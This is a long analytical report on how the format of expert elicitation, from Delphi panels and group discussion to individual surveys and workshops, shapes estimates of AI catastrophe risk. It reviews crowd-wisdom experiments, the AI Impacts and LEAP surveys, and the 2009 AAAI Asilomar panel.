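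Both sides are right about the data, and which finding matters depends on what the panel is for. A company that will hire one of the panellists as an adviser benefits if each of them has moved closer to the truth. An agency that will use only the panel's average gains nothing and may underestimate how much the experts disagree. The organiser can prevent this by keeping the experts' private first estimates. Anonymity did not stop the students' estimates from converging.

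### Who influences whom

*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola that varied who could see whose estimates. In some groups, everyone saw the same number of other people's estimates. These groups' means became more accurate because members with better estimates revised them less, while the rest moved towards those better estimates. Dalkey had noticed the same pattern among his students. Other groups were arranged as a star, in which everyone saw the estimate of one randomly chosen person at the centre. The group then moved towards that person's estimate, and whether this improved accuracy depended on which side of the group's mean the estimate was on.

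Becker and colleagues turn this into a rule of thumb using φ, the share of members whose first estimate is on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, φ is the chance that a dominant member will move the group's mean towards the truth. In the example at the start of this section, the mean was 30 and the truth was 40. Only the person who said 60 was above the mean, so φ was one third, and a randomly chosen dominant member would have made the group's estimate worse two times out of three.

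They expected φ to matter more in open discussion than in an exchange of numbers, because discussion lets a persuasive or talkative person gain much more influence. To test this, they recruited 4,000 people online and divided them into 200 groups of 20. Each group answered one question. Half of the groups discussed it for three minutes in a chat room. In the other half, members saw each other's numbers and revised their own several times, much as in a Delphi panel whose members give no reasons.

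| Groups | Share whose mean became more accurate |
|---|---|
| Exchange of numbers, all groups | 45% |
| Discussion, all groups | 54% |
| Discussion, most members on the truth's side of the mean | 69% |
| Discussion, most members on the other side | 40% |

Neither format's overall figure differs from a coin toss by more than chance would explain. A researcher would have concluded that discussion works or that it does harm, depending on which kind of question they happened to pick. φ made little difference to the results of exchanging numbers.

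The most talkative members steered the discussions. A group was more likely to improve if the initial estimate of the person who sent the most messages was on the same side of the group's mean as the true answer. But talkativeness was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (0.05 in this experiment and −0.01 in older data). The participants were all anonymous strangers. Anonymity can hide a person's title, but it doesn't stop someone from typing more than everyone else. Becker and colleagues recommend making sure that all members contribute equally, perhaps by having them talk in small overlapping groups, but they did not test either measure.

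An AI risk panel can't calculate its φ, because that requires the true answer. In the first section's example, one expert's estimate of 50% pulled the mean of five estimates up to 12.6%, and the other four estimates were below that. A randomly chosen dominant member would therefore probably pull the mean down, which is the right direction only if the true probability is below 12.6%. This means the panel can't know in advance whether a format that gives a dominant member more power will move the mean in the right direction.

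Some evidence suggests that groups with lopsided estimates can be more accurate when a few members dominate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few first estimates were extremely high, groups in which some members had much more influence than others tended to end up more accurate. Equal influence was better when the estimates were spread more evenly. This is because one extreme guess can badly distort a simple mean, while a randomly chosen influential member is unlikely to have made that guess. But an organiser can get much of the same protection by taking the median, without letting anyone dominate.

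Feedback can also guide people towards the right answer if the organiser already knows it. National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment by a researcher named King, in which people's guesses got worse when they saw random earlier guesses but recovered when they saw the best guess so far. The organiser of an AI risk panel can't give this kind of feedback, because nobody knows which estimate is closest to the truth.

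### Adding reasons to the numbers

Lorenz's students saw numbers without explanations. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that this was why the groups had learned so little. They gave University of Pennsylvania undergraduates 16 questions, such as the percentage of American deaths due to heart disease. Some students worked alone and answered each question twice. Others answered alone, spent 90 seconds discussing their estimates and reasons online in groups of 8 to 10, and then answered again privately. The students who discussed the questions gave significantly better second answers on 12 of the 16, while those who worked alone did not improve on any.

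This result doesn't directly answer Lorenz and colleagues, because Gürçay and colleagues used a different measure, the errors of individuals. The students' answers also converged on nearly all of the questions, and by the arithmetic above, convergence alone can reduce individuals' errors. Becker and colleagues reanalysed the data using the groups' means and found that discussion had improved 55% of them, which is not clearly better than chance. So the students learned from one another, but it's uncertain whether discussion made the groups as a whole more accurate.

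Researchers have tested the safeguard of showing reasons together with the numbers more directly than most other safeguards. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 study by Best, in which a Delphi group that received both statistics and reasons was more accurate than one that received only statistics, and a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl, in which either kind of feedback was better than none. Dalkey's students gained nothing from reading reasons, as the previous section explained, but their reasons contained no new facts. Reasons probably improve accuracy when they contain new information and do little for it otherwise, though they still record why an expert changed an estimate.

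### Many small debates

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2015 experiment with 5,180 people in the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires. A speaker read out eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and each person had 20 seconds to write down each answer. People then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again alone.

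The main analysis uses the 280 groups with complete records. The average of only four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 first estimates. A second chance to think can't explain much of this improvement, because the crowd's error fell by less than 3% between the first and second answers to the four questions that the groups had not discussed.

To work out how the groups had reached their answers in that minute, Navajas and colleagues calculated what each group would have answered under simple rules, such as taking the median or adopting the most confident member's estimate. The groups' real answers were more accurate than those from any of the seven rules. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the biggest contributor to their agreement, at 7.7 out of 10. This fits the comparison with the rules,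 although people may not know why they agreed, and reasoning is a flattering explanation.

In this experiment, members could also privately write down a different number after their group had agreed on an answer. The average of these private revisions was more accurate overall than the average of the agreed answers, although the result varied with the question. The private answers always came later, so some of the advantage might come from the extra time. Still, the comparison supports ending a workshop with a private estimate from each expert instead of a joint figure, and collecting these estimates takes the organiser only a few minutes.

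People's answers moved closer together within each group but further apart between groups. Averaging the revised estimates of people from different groups therefore worked much better than averaging those of people who had talked to one another, and reduced the error by about a quarter. An organiser with sixty AI experts could apply this by seating them at a dozen tables, out of earshot of one another, and averaging across the tables, rather than holding a plenary debate in which all sixty could make the same mistake.

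### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Gürçay et al. and Farrell looked at individuals, who nearly always gain from hearing others. Lorenz et al. and Becker et al. looked at the group's average, which often doesn't change or gets worse. These findings are compatible, and people who cite only one of them tend to overstate the case for or against discussion.

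The experiments also differed in whether participants could discuss their estimates. Lorenz's students could see that someone had given a very high number, but they couldn't ask why. In a face-to-face group of five, a person who thinks a tower is 3,000 metres tall can learn within seconds that this is absurd. The size and number of groups matter too. Navajas and colleagues averaged over several separate debates, so errors caused by a persuasive member in one group could cancel out those in another. Becker and colleagues tested whether each group of 20 improved on its own, so other groups could not offset its errors.

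The first estimates also vary between sets of questions. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which uses a mathematical model to reproduce an earlier experiment, concludes that whether influence helps overall is an ill-defined question, because the answer depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. Becker and colleagues' results support this. For AI risk, nobody knows how accurate the first estimates are, so no experiment can establish in advance whether a given panel should discuss its estimates.

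All of these researchers collected private first estimates, including from the groups that went on to talk, because they needed them to measure any change. Since every group gave first estimates, the experiments don't show how much writing down an answer first protects a person from the influence of others. The case for that safeguard rests on Asch's line judgements and on the value of having a baseline.

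### Facts that only one member knows

Experts meet partly because each of them knows things the others don't. In the 1980s Garold Stasser and William Titus found that group discussions concentrate on what everyone already knows. Chance may explain part of this. Suppose five panellists are discussing whether a criminal group could steal a company's AI model, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning any particular fact they know. A fact that all five know goes unmentioned only if all five leave it out, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A fact that only one of them knows, such as that the company's contractors share a password, comes up with probability 30%, so the panel will probably not hear it even if it is the most useful fact any of them has.

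A moderator can reduce the problem by collecting each expert's reasons in writing before the discussion and circulating all of them. In the model above, a fact that an expert has written down is certain to reach the others. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran found that giving groups an extra fact made them more accurate. This suggests that such facts are worth collecting, although in their experiment the fact came from the organisers rather than from a member.

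Discussion also tends to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned, so that its position becomes more extreme than the average of their earlier views. Psychologists call this group polarization. One explanation is that members of such a group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour. Ten people who all work on preventing AI catastrophe might therefore leave a workshop more worried than they arrived, and ten sceptics might leave theirs less worried, even if neither group heard any new facts.

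Navajas and colleagues connect this effect to the growing distance between their groups' answers. Another possible explanation for that distance is that each group leaned towards one member. A single guess varies much more from group to group than the average of five independent guesses, so this would also have moved the groups' answers further apart. The groups' answers were better than those of their most confident members, which is evidence against simple dominance, but both effects may have been present. An organiser can guard against either by recruiting people with different views and by comparing several separate groups. If one group answers 2% and another 30%, readers learn that the answer depended on who was in the group.

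Franzen and Mader describe a small experiment by Mallinson and Hatemi, with 58 participants, in which face-to-face discussion changed more people's minds than written information did. Of those who discussed a local political issue for 30 to 45 minutes, 38% changed their minds, compared with 8% of those who read information that contradicted their opinion. The issue had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the people who changed their minds had learned something or given in.

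### Who speaks first and who has status

In 2009, Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff studied how people with dominant personalities gain influence. They had small groups of students solve problems together, including mathematical ones, and found that dominant members seemed more competent to the rest of the group than they were. These members tended to speak up early and often, and groups usually settled on the first answer anyone proposed because few people offered an alternative.

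This supports asking senior members to speak last. If the head of a laboratory has already said 1%, a junior researcher has to contradict them to say 20%. Speaking first avoids this. The evidence is indirect, because Anderson and Kilduff observed who spoke first and did not assign people to do so. The precaution is easy to take and has a plausible rationale, but it still needs a proper test, which would choose at random whether the senior member speaks first or last and then compare the accuracy of the private final estimates.

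A panel might benefit from letting its senior members dominate if they were more accurate than the others. The modelling study *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018) finds that groups perform well when each member's influence matches their skill and poorly when it doesn't. It also finds that simple averaging beats discussion when members are about equally skilled.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether experts' status matches their skill. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in fields such as animal health, public health and ecology. After short introductions, participants privately rated how well they expected themselves and everyone else to do on a set of factual questions. They then answered five to ten such questions in private, saw the group's estimates on a screen, discussed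 the differences with a facilitator, and answered again in private.

The experts agreed closely on which of them were best. Their self-ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with their peers' ratings of them, even where most participants had known one another for only a few minutes. People with more years of experience generally received higher ratings.

But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. Burgman and colleagues correlated experts' ratings with the size of their errors, so a negative correlation means that highly rated experts did better. Across the six workshops, the correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, and none was statistically significant.

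Status may still have some value, because each workshop had only 13 to 25 participants, too few to detect a modest relationship, and most of the correlations were negative. Their average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18 in both rounds. Squared, that means status would account for around 3% of the differences in accuracy, so a panel that defers to its most respected member is relying on a very weak signal.

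*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a similar result for 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Neither age, academic title nor type of employer clearly predicted who would be accurate. The 54 who had published at least one report or paper were somewhat better calibrated than the rest.

These findings weaken the objection that anonymity hides who knows most. But in most of Burgman's workshops everyone worked in roughly the same area. On an AI risk panel that mixes several fields, an organiser could show each person's field next to their reasons and leave out names and job titles.

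The experts' average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. Some of that improvement could reflect convergence, as with Gürçay's students, and Burgman and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without feedback. For an organiser, it is more useful to compare the group with its most highly regarded member. The average of the private final estimates was about as accurate as that member's answer or better. It was much more accurate in several workshops and slightly less accurate in one.

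Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to find the accurate members is to test them on questions from their own field. Only one of the 124 people they invited refused to make their estimates available. An AI risk panel could open with ten questions about unpublished security tests or model evaluations whose results the organiser already has. The answers would show which members know the current state of the field, but not whose forecasts for the end of the century are right.

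## Individual surveys of AI researchers

Having experts answer separately is the surest way to stop them from influencing one another during an exercise. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who publish AI research this way and reported the medians and means of their answers. But the wording of a question can also influence an expert's answer, and most of the people AI Impacts invited never replied.

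### Whom AI Impacts asked

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one journal and whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. Another team could repeat this selection from the published proceedings, whereas Sackman had complained that nobody could repeat the way Delphi organisers chose their experts.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains how the organisers tried to get a fair cross-section of these authors to reply. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people who worry about extinction had no special reason to accept. AI Impacts also paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part, 15% of those invited.

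Publishing a paper at a leading conference shows that a researcher understands machine learning, but estimating extinction risk also requires other knowledge. Sarma and colleagues add that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

### Four questions about the worst outcome

AI Impacts gives most of its questions to a randomly chosen 5% to 50% of respondents. This lets it cover more topics and test how much wording matters by giving different versions of a question to similar groups. In 2023, about half of the respondents answered a general question about extinction, and about a quarter answered each of two variants. Everyone also gave probabilities for long-run effects, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

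| What respondents gave a probability for in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 5% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

For the last of these questions, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the same median of 5% among the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey.

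The figure for loss of control is inconsistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people who answered the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Perhaps naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine.

AI Impacts combines the versions of the question by using the answers to one to infer a minimum for another. It argues that if people put the risk within 100 years at 5%, they must put the risk over all time at 5% or more. By the same logic, the 10% for loss of control implies that they put the risk from all causes at 10% or more, but when AI Impacts asked similar people directly, the median was 5%. Since respondents' answers aren't consistent in this way, it's safer to report each median with its own question.

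It's also unclear which catastrophe the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to include futures in which people survive but have lost all say over what happens. Some respondents commented that they were thinking of risks other than extinction, and AI Impacts accepts that extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Newspapers that shorten the result to "a 5% chance of extinction" may therefore misreport what the researchers believe.

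### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts asked researchers the questions again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey was larger. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports the main figures. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

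The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also pooled the answers of the 1,489 people who responded to any of the three versions of the question, which gave a mean of 18.2%. Of these respondents, 51% put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in 14 months, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this because people prefer round numbers. Suppose 49% of respondents say 10% or more and the rest say 5% or less, with a median of 5%. If two people in every hundred raise their answer from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%. The real figures were close to this threshold. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording, and in 2024 the pooled share was 51%. AI researchers probably became more worried, but their level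 of worry came nowhere near doubling.

AI researchers also disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) points out that their answers to the general question in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The relation between error and variance in the previous section implies that the average squared error of individual answers can't be smaller than the variance of those answers, so many of the researchers must be far from the truth, whatever it is. AI Impacts makes the same point, and adds that this doesn't tell us whether the group's combined answer is accurate.

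The surveys' main weakness is that they reveal little about respondents' reasons. AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents open-ended questions, but most of the data is numerical. If one researcher says 1% and another says 40%, a regulator usually can't tell whether they disagree about the technology, how governments would respond, or what counts as disempowerment.

### How far the wording moves the answers

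Wording affects dates more than anything else in these surveys. In 2024 the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. The gap was wider in 2023, when the dates were 2047 and 2116.

An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation as soon as they can do every task. Portfolio reports that the organisers aren't sure why the dates are so far apart, though the definitions and the form of the questions may contribute. In 2026, a government would have had 16 or 72 years to prepare, depending on which date it relied on.

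Asking people to name a risk also gives a different impression from asking them to estimate its probability. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because someone can believe that extinction is a real possibility and still worry more about fake videos. In AI Impacts' own 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought that AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 43% for AI causing a catastrophe.

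Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. Asking about extinction does encourage people to treat it as a serious possibility, and the open-ended question is a useful check on that, but a regulator who wants a probability of extinction has to ask for it. AI Impacts limits the problem by asking half of its respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before it mentions extinction.

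The format of the answer may matter even more. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tested this on members of the public, not experts. According to AI Impacts, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way.

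The institute changed the format and gave examples at the same time, so the examples may have affected answers more than the format did. A person who has just read the lightning example may start from 1 in 300,000 and adjust from there, much as someone asked for a percentage may start from the whole numbers between 0 and 100.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents made a similar mistake. It argues that a researcher who really believed in a one-in-a-million chance would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable AI had had more time to notice such a mistake, yet their figures were similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. These are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among researchers, but they don't replace a test. AI Impacts could run one by asking a random tenth of its next respondents for odds, with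 and without the examples.

### The people who didn't reply

A response rate of 10% or 15% isn't unusual for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for those sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A low rate does no harm if those who reply hold the same views as those who don't. Let *r* be the share of invited people who reply, *a* the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more, and *b* the share of non-respondents who would have done so. Then

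share of all invited researchers = *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*

In 2024 about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and 51% of those respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If the same share of nonrespondents held that view, then about half of all invited researchers did. If only 30% of nonrespondents did, the overall share was about 32% (0.1 × 0.51 + 0.9 × 0.30). Because nonrespondents outnumbered respondents nine to one, the 1,500 responses can't establish the overall share without some evidence about the nonrespondents' views.

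Of the people who answered at least one question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 95% reached the end, so very few could have left in annoyance at the questions on extinction. AI Impacts calculates that even if the least worried 5% had left and another 5% had skipped the question, the median would still have been 5%. This evidence is convincing for people who began the survey, but it doesn't cover the 85% who never started.

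AI Impacts also found a median of 5% among respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on the survey out of fear of its subject, so worried enthusiasts can't have produced the 5% median by replying in large numbers.

It is harder to rule out the opposite problem, that sceptics stay away because they dislike such surveys. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent harmful consequences of this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to show how common that attitude is.

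Differences between demographic groups seem to matter less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* finds that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, but they made up only a tenth of those invited. People who had taken their first degree in Asia replied slightly less often than average and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so a balanced sample might have produced higher estimates. A more serious problem is coverage of the companies that build the most capable systems. Portfolio reports that their staff are probably underrepresented because they publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its list.

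### The survey reported in November 2026

Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't match the AI Impacts survey published two months earlier, in which 34% of respondents said a slower global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a faster pace and 29% said the current pace.

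Sandle was probably describing a survey by the news site Cybernews, since the dates and subject match. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article on the survey, reports that Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026 and that almost 40% wanted to slow development. Cybernews also asked about AI systems that improve themselves, the subject of Sandle's headline.

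Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample of AI researchers, a result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The Cybernews answers are also hard to compare with AI Impacts' probabilities. When asked whether a self-improving system could become a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% of respondents called this very plausible and 33.3% called it somewhat plausible. One researcher may use "somewhat plausible" for a 2% chance and another for a 40% chance.

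### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so a change in the median can mean that researchers changed their minds or that different researchers replied. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people in repeated waves. LEAP also compares its experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public, and scores forecasts once their outcomes are known.

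For example, the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts by experts, superforecasters and members of the public, made in spring 2026, of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with 80% success. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Some forecasts were for the end of 2026, so the institute could score them within a year, and all three groups' medians for that date were between 3 and 4 hours. The median expert expected models to reach 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

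The institute publishes results while the panel is still running, so panellists can read the group's earlier answers before they respond again. This makes LEAP more like a Delphi panel than a one-off survey is. News during a survey period could also give late respondents information that early ones didn't have. For example, on 8 May 2026, towards the end of that spring's survey period, the research organisation METR added a much-discussed new model to the benchmark in question.

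The 2025 forecasts show the same wide disagreement as the AI Impacts surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

LEAP also provides an example of an error in reporting a survey rather than in answering one. The institute wanted a question about AI progress that it could score later, so it asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It restored the original wording after criticism, according to an update under the institute's *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

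The two statements can differ widely, because experts with very different views about the chance of rapid progress can give the same answer. An expert who is sure that progress will be middling, and that 23% of the panel will still call it rapid, answers 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone on the panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to, also answers 23%.

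In late spring 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to cause a disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek summary of an article by the news agency of that name, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt so far at forecasting AI. Its own view is that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high. LEAP's figure isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 10% because the two surveys count different outcomes. Only LEAP would count an AI-caused pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, and only AI Impacts would count a future in which everyone lives under the permanent control of machines.

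### Pressure outside the room

Researchers who answer a survey alone can give their estimates without facing a senior colleague's disapproval. But their answers can still reflect earlier influences, because they have spent years reading the same papers as other respondents, working for employers with an interest in the subject and listening to the field's most prominent figures.

Shared reading is a problem even when nobody feels any pressure. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, then the mean of *n* answers is only as precise as the mean of this many independent ones:

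*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the errors of the 1,489 people who answered the extinction questions in 2024 had a pairwise correlation of 0.01, their answers would be equivalent to about 94 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 10. Nobody can measure this correlation for questions about extinction, since that would require knowing the errors. But even a weak tendency to make the same mistakes would remove most of the benefit of such a large sample.

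The evidence that social pressure changes what AI researchers say is mainly testimony. The Center for AI Safety writes in its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks. It was introducing a declaration meant to overcome that difficulty, so it had a reason to stress it. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, he claimed that many people in the industry privately fear that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

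Some AI researchers have publicly estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who was working at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Smartmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* describes a series of video interviews in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and Geoffrey Irving, who used to work there, put it at about one half.

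These statements show that current employees can give a high estimate and keep their jobs, at least for a while, but not how many others stay quiet. The interview organisers found people through their own contacts, and most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say. Public statements are subject to the kind of selection bias that AI Impacts tries to avoid.

Employers could distort estimates in either direction. A company might want its staff to play down the danger to avoid alarming customers and regulators, or to exaggerate it to make its product sound powerful. When the interviews turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. In 2023, AI Impacts checked respondents from industry and academia separately and found a median of at least 5% in each group. The result therefore doesn't come from one kind of employer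 alone, but the check would miss any bias that both groups share, or any bias specific to the few companies whose staff rarely appear in the sample.

The other suspected influences, fear for one's reputation and deference to famous colleagues, are plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish them. Anonymity didn't prevent conformity in Crutchfield's experiment, and an AI researcher who has heard a Nobel laureate's estimate may give a similar one in a private survey. An organiser could measure how much researchers adjust their estimates for an audience by telling a random half of respondents that their names would appear next to their answers, then comparing the two halves.

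### Comparing survey answers with group answers

To find out whether a group format changes estimates of AI risk, an organiser would have to recruit AI experts, collect a private estimate from each, and randomly assign half to discuss the question and half to reconsider it alone for the same length of time. All would then answer again in private. The effect of discussion would be the difference between the two halves' changes in estimates.

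Neither AI Impacts nor LEAP provides this comparison. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to question wordings, but everyone answers alone. LEAP's panellists may change their estimates between waves for many reasons, including new AI models. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes somewhat closer, because it surveyed an audience at Harvard University before and after an event about the risk. But the audience had chosen to attend, and its members weren't selected as experts. Without a similar group that did not attend, the effect of the event on any change in views can't be separated from the effect of answering a second time.

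Comparing the published median of a survey with that of a workshop doesn't show the effect of discussion, because the two groups' answers can differ widely before any discussion takes place. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event began, the Harvard audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the 2023 median of 5% among AI researchers. The organisers attributed the gap to who had come, the altered wording, the use of ranges instead of free numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

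## Expert meetings, focus groups and workshops on advanced AI

Most expert meetings on AI risk produce no median estimate. The participants talk for a day or more, and some of them later write a report that describes the group's opinions with words like "most" and "several". Two such meetings, held 16 years apart, discussed what the computer scientist I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

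### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the two chairs. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes them as leading AI researchers. Selman recalls in later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the warnings about risk came from outside AI, so the most worried people were probably not on the panel.

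The members worked in three teams. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) lists their subjects as near-term opportunities and concerns, more speculative long-term outcomes, and legal and ethical questions. After several months of emails and phone calls, the panel met at Asilomar, California, at the end of February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, and the panel's chairs hoped to write a report as crisp as the biologists'. The chairs saw less urgency in AI, where researchers found progress somewhat disappointing.

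The long-term team examined the intelligence explosion. The chairs' report calls the team a "focus group", but it was an ordinary working party. AAAI had encouraged doubt by asking the panel to address the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the future. The team began with fears that science fiction had made popular, though it also read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. A team that starts from fiction will probably find more to dismiss than one that starts from the best technical argument.

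Horvitz and Selman wrote the report themselves and published it in August 2009. It describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Some panellists wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish several kinds. The panellists also shared a sense that researchers should find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. The team recommended telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why AI scientists felt comfortable.

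The report doesn't contain that explanation, and the closest it comes to a reason is the remark about disappointing progress. It also doesn't give the number of members who were sceptical, or how low they thought the probability was. It switches between "the panel" and "the group", so the sceptics may have been all 25 members or mainly the long-term team, which would have had about eight if the chairs divided the panel evenly. Horvitz and Selman could have written the same sentences even if three members had thought an intelligence explosion likely. They called the document an interim report, and a book reprinted it three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012).

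These gaps matter more now that opinion has changed. According to Selman's slides, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently within five years, mainly because machine perception had started to work. In September 2026 Horvitz and another panel member, Sheila McIlraith, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with 20 co-authors (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It calls the evidence preliminary and mixed, but considers an intelligence explosion possible and urges governments to prepare for one. The 2009 report doesn't give individual views, so readers can't tell from it whether Horvitz or McIlraith changed their mind. If the chairs had listed the panel's reasons for scepticism, and one had been that computers couldn't recognise a cat in a photograph, a reader in 2014 could have discounted that reason and judged how much scepticism the others still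 justified.

### A questionnaire from the summer before

In July 2008, Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks and circulated an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median probabilities that participants gave for disasters before 2100. The table shows five of the eight causes in the questionnaire.

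| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |

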